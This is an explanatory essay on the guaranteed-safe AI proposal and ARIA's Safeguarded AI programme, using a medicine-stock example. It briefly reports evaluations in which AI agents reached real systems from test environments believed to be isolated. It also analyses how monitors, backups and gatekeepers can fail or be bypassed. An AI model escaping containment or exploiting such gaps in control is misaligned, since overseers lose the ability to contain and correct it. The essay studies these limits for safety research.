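A plan with a valid safety proof can still cause harm if the world model is wrong. To address this, Dalrymple and colleagues propose building wider uncertainty into the model, monitoring the system while it runs, and verifying it for shorter periods.

### Covering what nobody can predict

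The world model should include every future effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, *over-approximate* these effects. An over-approximation allows everything that can really happen, and usually some things that can't. In the example, the stock changes from week to week as

next stock = stock + delivery − demand

Nobody can predict next week's demand exactly, but it may always lie between 800 and 1,200 packs. If the supplier can deliver up to 1,300 packs a week, topping up the stock to 1,200 every Monday keeps the hospitals supplied for any demand in that range. The model is imprecise but *sound*, meaning it never rules out something that can happen. The range of demand plays the same role as the disturbance bound of a robust invariant set.

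Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, because such a model would itself amount to a general AI. They suggest *nondeterminism* instead. The model lists possible behaviours for each person without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to prove safety for all of them.

The uncertainty can also concern the model as a whole. Suppose that the model is wrong with a probability of at most p in each step, and that a plan is provably safe in the model. Then, according to a footnote in the paper, the plan is safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − p)ⁿ (p is ε in the footnote). If p is 1% per week, the guarantee for a year is 59%. A guarantee of 99% for a year needs a p of about 0.02%, or one wrong week in a hundred years, and nobody has the records to show that a model involving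 people is wrong that rarely. As in the driving certificates, p has to limit the risk in every week, not just on average.

Wider uncertainty also leaves fewer permitted plans. If demand can reach 1,400 packs while deliveries stay at 1,300, a stock of 3,000 may run out after 30 weeks, and any larger stock may eventually run out too. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on when people can justifiably rely on AI systems, proves this more generally. The most permissive sound safeguard accepts an action only if it is acceptable in every possible world that fits the observations, so adding possible worlds can only remove permitted actions.

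Critics therefore object that a sound model of an open setting will be vacuous, because it has to allow so many outcomes that no useful plan passes. Suppose a chatbot advises someone to go for a walk. A sound model has to allow every human reaction, including that the person walks onto a motorway, so the verifier has to reject the advice.

One reply is that a crude model is enough for some questions. A virus that can't enter human cells can't infect anyone, so a screening program could reject every DNA order that codes for a protein able to get a virus into a human cell, without predicting the course of an illness. The program would also reject some useful gene therapies and need a separate test for toxins, but many harmless orders would pass. No similar shortcut is known for conversations.

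Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the system needs accurate predictions only for its own plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. The system's internal model might also be as hard to inspect as the system itself.

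Their most general reply is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps because a hospital pharmacist can then challenge the claim that demand never exceeds 1,200 packs, but an explicit assumption can still be false.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, for any non-trivial set of dangerous programs of the kind it considers, every automatic guardrail either lets some of them through or blocks some programs outside the set. This is compatible with the proposal, because a verifier is allowed to block harmless plans and blocks every plan that comes without a valid proof. The theorem therefore limits how many useful plans can pass, not how safe the accepted ones are. The paper also shows that a finite list of forbidden programs always misses some dangerous ones,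 which is a reason to require a proof for each plan instead of maintaining a blacklist.

### Monitoring and a backup

If the model assumes that demand never exceeds 1,200 packs and the hospitals use 1,250, the model is wrong, and a monitor that compares predictions with observations can detect this. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest disabling the AI system when such mismatches appear. If switching it off is itself dangerous, a trustworthy backup has to bring the system into a safe state.

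In the driving example, the backup has a smaller specification and its own world model with weaker assumptions. The separate model is important because the backup takes over when the main model has failed. If the planner has relied on a wrong map, a backup that uses the same map may drive into the same obstacle.

The guarantee holds only if the world model is right, so a monitor is needed to check the model as the system runs. Some critics find this odd, since a real guarantee would make monitoring unnecessary. The protection depends on how well the monitor can notice an error while the backup can still prevent harm. Statistical monitors of robots can miss a fault that causes a failure within two seconds, and an AI system acting through software may cause a failure even faster.

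### Weekly certificates that have to connect

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI system for a limited period. If the verifier doesn't approve another period before that one ends, operations shut down or go into a safe mode. A week of operation is easier to verify than a decade, because less can happen in it and the next certificate can start from new measurements.

Dividing a year into weeks doesn't by itself reduce the risk. If the model has a 1% chance of being wrong each week, 52 weekly certificates together guarantee a 59% chance of staying safe all year, the same as one certificate for the year. The new measurements help only if they make the model more reliable or let people correct the plan.

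Each certified period must also end in a state from which the verifier can issue another certificate. Suppose again that demand can reach 1,400 packs a week and deliveries are limited to 1,300. A one-week certificate requires only that the hospitals don't run out during that week, so it passes whenever the stock is at least 100 packs. If demand is always at its maximum, a stock of 3,000 shrinks by 100 a week. The first 30 certificates pass, and all of them are correct. The 31st fails because the stock is zero, which is too late to prevent a shortage.

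Now suppose that a second supplier can add 200 packs a week but needs three weeks' notice. The hospitals can lose 300 packs during those three weeks, so they must call this supplier while they still have at least 300. The certificate should therefore also require that each week ends with at least 300 packs in stock:

| What the weekly certificate requires | Certificates that pass at maximum demand | Stock when the next one fails | What happens then |
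|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage during the week | 30 | 0 | shortage for three weeks |
| No shortage, and at least 300 packs at the end | 27 | 300 | stock lasts until the second supplier delivers |

With the second requirement, one-week certificates give lasting safety. This property is called recursive feasibility, and predictive controllers usually get it from a terminal set. Engineers use the same rule to run an untrusted controller alongside a trusted one. The untrusted controller may take its next step if the trusted one could still take over safely afterwards.

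Short guarantees are therefore useful, but someone has to supply the set of states from which the backup works. Finding that set takes one subtraction in the medicine example. For a plan that changes how a country's hospitals work, it means proving that people could still run the hospitals without the AI system after every permitted outcome.

### A drift that no weekly check can detect

The stock of medicine is easy to count. Suppose instead that the backup is the hospital's pharmacists, who would have to order by hand if the AI planner failed. While the planner works well, they get out of practice. Let their loss of skill be 0 when they are fully practised and 1 when they can barely take over without causing a shortage. The world model treats their skill as constant, but the loss actually grows by 0.02 a week.

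After 50 weeks, the loss reaches 1 and uses up the tolerance. From week 51 onward, the pharmacists can't take over in time. Every weekly check of stocks, deliveries and demand has been correct, and the next one will be too. The certificate's only false part is its assumption about the backup, which nobody has measured. If the planner keeps working, the problem can go unnoticed for years.

This is error accumulation with an amplification factor of 1. Shorter certificates don't slow it down. With daily certificates, the loss is less than 0.003 per day, but the total still reaches 1 after 350 days, which is again 50 weeks. If ten quantities drift at this rate and share the same tolerance, they use it up in five weeks.

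If the modellers know about the drift, they can include it in the world model, and the verifier will stop issuing certificates after 50 weeks. A better solution is to hold drills. If a drill every ten weeks brings the loss back to 0.1 or less, the loss never exceeds 0.3. The drills have to compare the pharmacists' performance with a fixed standard, for the same reason that a fishery's stock floor must not be lowered as the stock declines.

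But modellers can make these corrections only if they know that the quantity matters. An over-approximation covers unknown values of the quantities in the model, but it does not cover quantities that nobody included.

### Errors outside the assumed bound

A loss of 0.02 a week at least leaves time to discover it, but other errors are large from the start. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a planner can't protect against a hazard missing from its cost function, and that a verified action filter can fail when its assumptions about the state or the timing don't hold. In such cases, the assumed error bound no longer gives any information about the real error.

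If the hospitals' world model leaves out the possibility of a cyberattack on the ordering system, allowing for a wider range of demand doesn't help. An attack could cut deliveries from 1,300 to zero. In 2026, AI developers reported evaluations in which AI agents reached real systems from test environments that the developers had believed to be isolated. A proof that assumed isolation would have been worthless, because its model would have omitted a route to the outside rather than gotten a number slightly wrong.

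Large errors can occur even in software, where formal proofs work best. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose extending the proofs to the hardware and designing it to reveal tampering. This removes one gap, but the extended proof relies on a model of the device and of what an attacker can do to it.

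Better predictions don't necessarily close such gaps either. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a predictive model can learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility. A safety engineer also needs to know what happens to a particular car when visibility deteriorates, and at what point it has to stop. These limits and assumptions often aren't part of the learned model, so a monitor that uses only the model's predictions can't detect when they no longer apply.

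### From laboratories to societies

The proposal looks workable in an automated laboratory. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes a design in which an AI system plans experiments and a separate protocol controls the equipment. For each operation, the protocol reserves the equipment so that no other process can send it conflicting commands, simulates the operation, and tests the result against the safety limits. If the result is within them, the protocol carries out the operation and confirms that it is complete. The simulation covers the whole path to the target state, so a limit of 90 °C would block an operation that brings a liquid to 80 °C but briefly heats it to 95 °C on the way.

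The error bounds for controllers and robots rely on several conditions that such a laboratory can often meet. An AI plan to reorganise a country's hospitals meets few of them:

| Condition | Heating a liquid in a laboratory | Reorganising a country's hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| A distance between states | degrees Celsius | no agreed scale that combines health, cost, trust and dependence |
| A bound on the error per step | from repeated test runs | no repeats, and people react to the plan |
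| New measurements | after every operation | waiting times after weeks, effects on health after years |
| Power to correct | cooling or stopping | money can be moved quickly, but staff who have left may not return |
| A safe backup | switching off the heater, for many reactions | the old organisation, as long as it still exists |

One could replace the missing distance with something measurable, such as the length of waiting lists. But Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure may track harm closely in ordinary situations and stop doing so once a system optimises for it. A planner could shorten the lists by making it harder to get onto them, which would move the measured state toward the target and the real state away from it. As with learned world models, a planner that searches many plans is especially likely to find such a gap.

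Bounding the error is no easier. Past data can show how people responded to earlier reforms, but Dalrymple and colleagues themselves advise assuming that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. An over-approximation that includes every possible response brings back the problem of vacuous models.

People notice many kinds of harm without a planned measurement, unlike the error in the Patriot's clock. Patients complain, journalists investigate and courts hear cases. This feedback can reveal quantities that the world model left out, but it doesn't bound the model's error. It also works only if the people affected can still make the authorities change the plan.

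The applications in the 2024 paper range just as widely. One narrow example is translating a program from the programming language C into Rust. The specification is that both programs do the same thing and that the new one lacks certain security holes. The world model only has to cover the permitted inputs and a possible attacker's abilities. Other narrow examples are a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens. The broad examples are a medical adviser that needs a model of the human body and a "climate agent" that proposes ways to intervene in the climate, with proof that they stabilise it without harming ecosystems.

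This range weakens the case for the proposal as a general solution. The proposal matters mainly for AI systems with very broad abilities, but it is most clearly feasible for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that narrow successes would still be valuable, for instance by making power grids and water supplies harder to attack. They also intend their approach to be used alongside testing and other methods. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it leaves uses of AI outside the verified tasks without a guarantee.

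### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of the idea was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with Dalrymple as its first director. From 2024, it was meant to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. All outputs would pass through a "gatekeeper" made up of the three components. Nine teams were to prepare applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

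In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the project was supposed to develop would soon appear anyway. The programme would instead concentrate on tools for writing and checking proofs, and his favoured demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure.

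ARIA later also dropped the second phase of the applications in physical systems, although the existing projects could finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives a reason: the programme had hoped that developers might not make the riskiest AI systems openly available, and ARIA considers this hope refuted. This affects the whole gatekeeper idea, because a gatekeeper can block only the outputs that pass through it and offers no protection from an AI system that people can run without one.

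Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, another of the 2024 paper's authors, has succeeded him as director. Her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which is due to end in 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects in this field with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code in millions of Android devices.

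Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because a program's behaviour is much easier to model than a hospital system's. As a precedent, Ammann cites earlier work by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software withstood prolonged attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. Writing such proofs for large systems has been very laborious, and the people running the programme are betting that AI can do most of that work.

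The new plan is also more modest about open-ended subjects. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues imagined an AI system with verified plans for stabilising the climate. Ammann's plan still includes models of the climate, epidemics and the economy, but "certified autonomy" is not the goal there. Ammann suggests checking whether such models are consistent instead of whether they are correct. This can reveal contradictions between parts of a model, but a consistent model can still make wrong predictions about the climate.

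ARIA's accounts of the programme in 2026 contain no demonstration of a gatekeeper with safety figures, such as the share of dangerous plans it blocked or the rate at which verified plans failed. The project closest to the medicine example has interviewed more than 80 professionals in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled their processes mathematically. Another project, described in PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries in the British power grid, and to make its test platform work with the gatekeeper. Its two listed results are a learning method for coordinating many such devices and a way for data centres to help stabilise the grid's frequency, and neither tests a gatekeeper. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* said, when it invited teams to apply, that success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper works in a safety-critical field.
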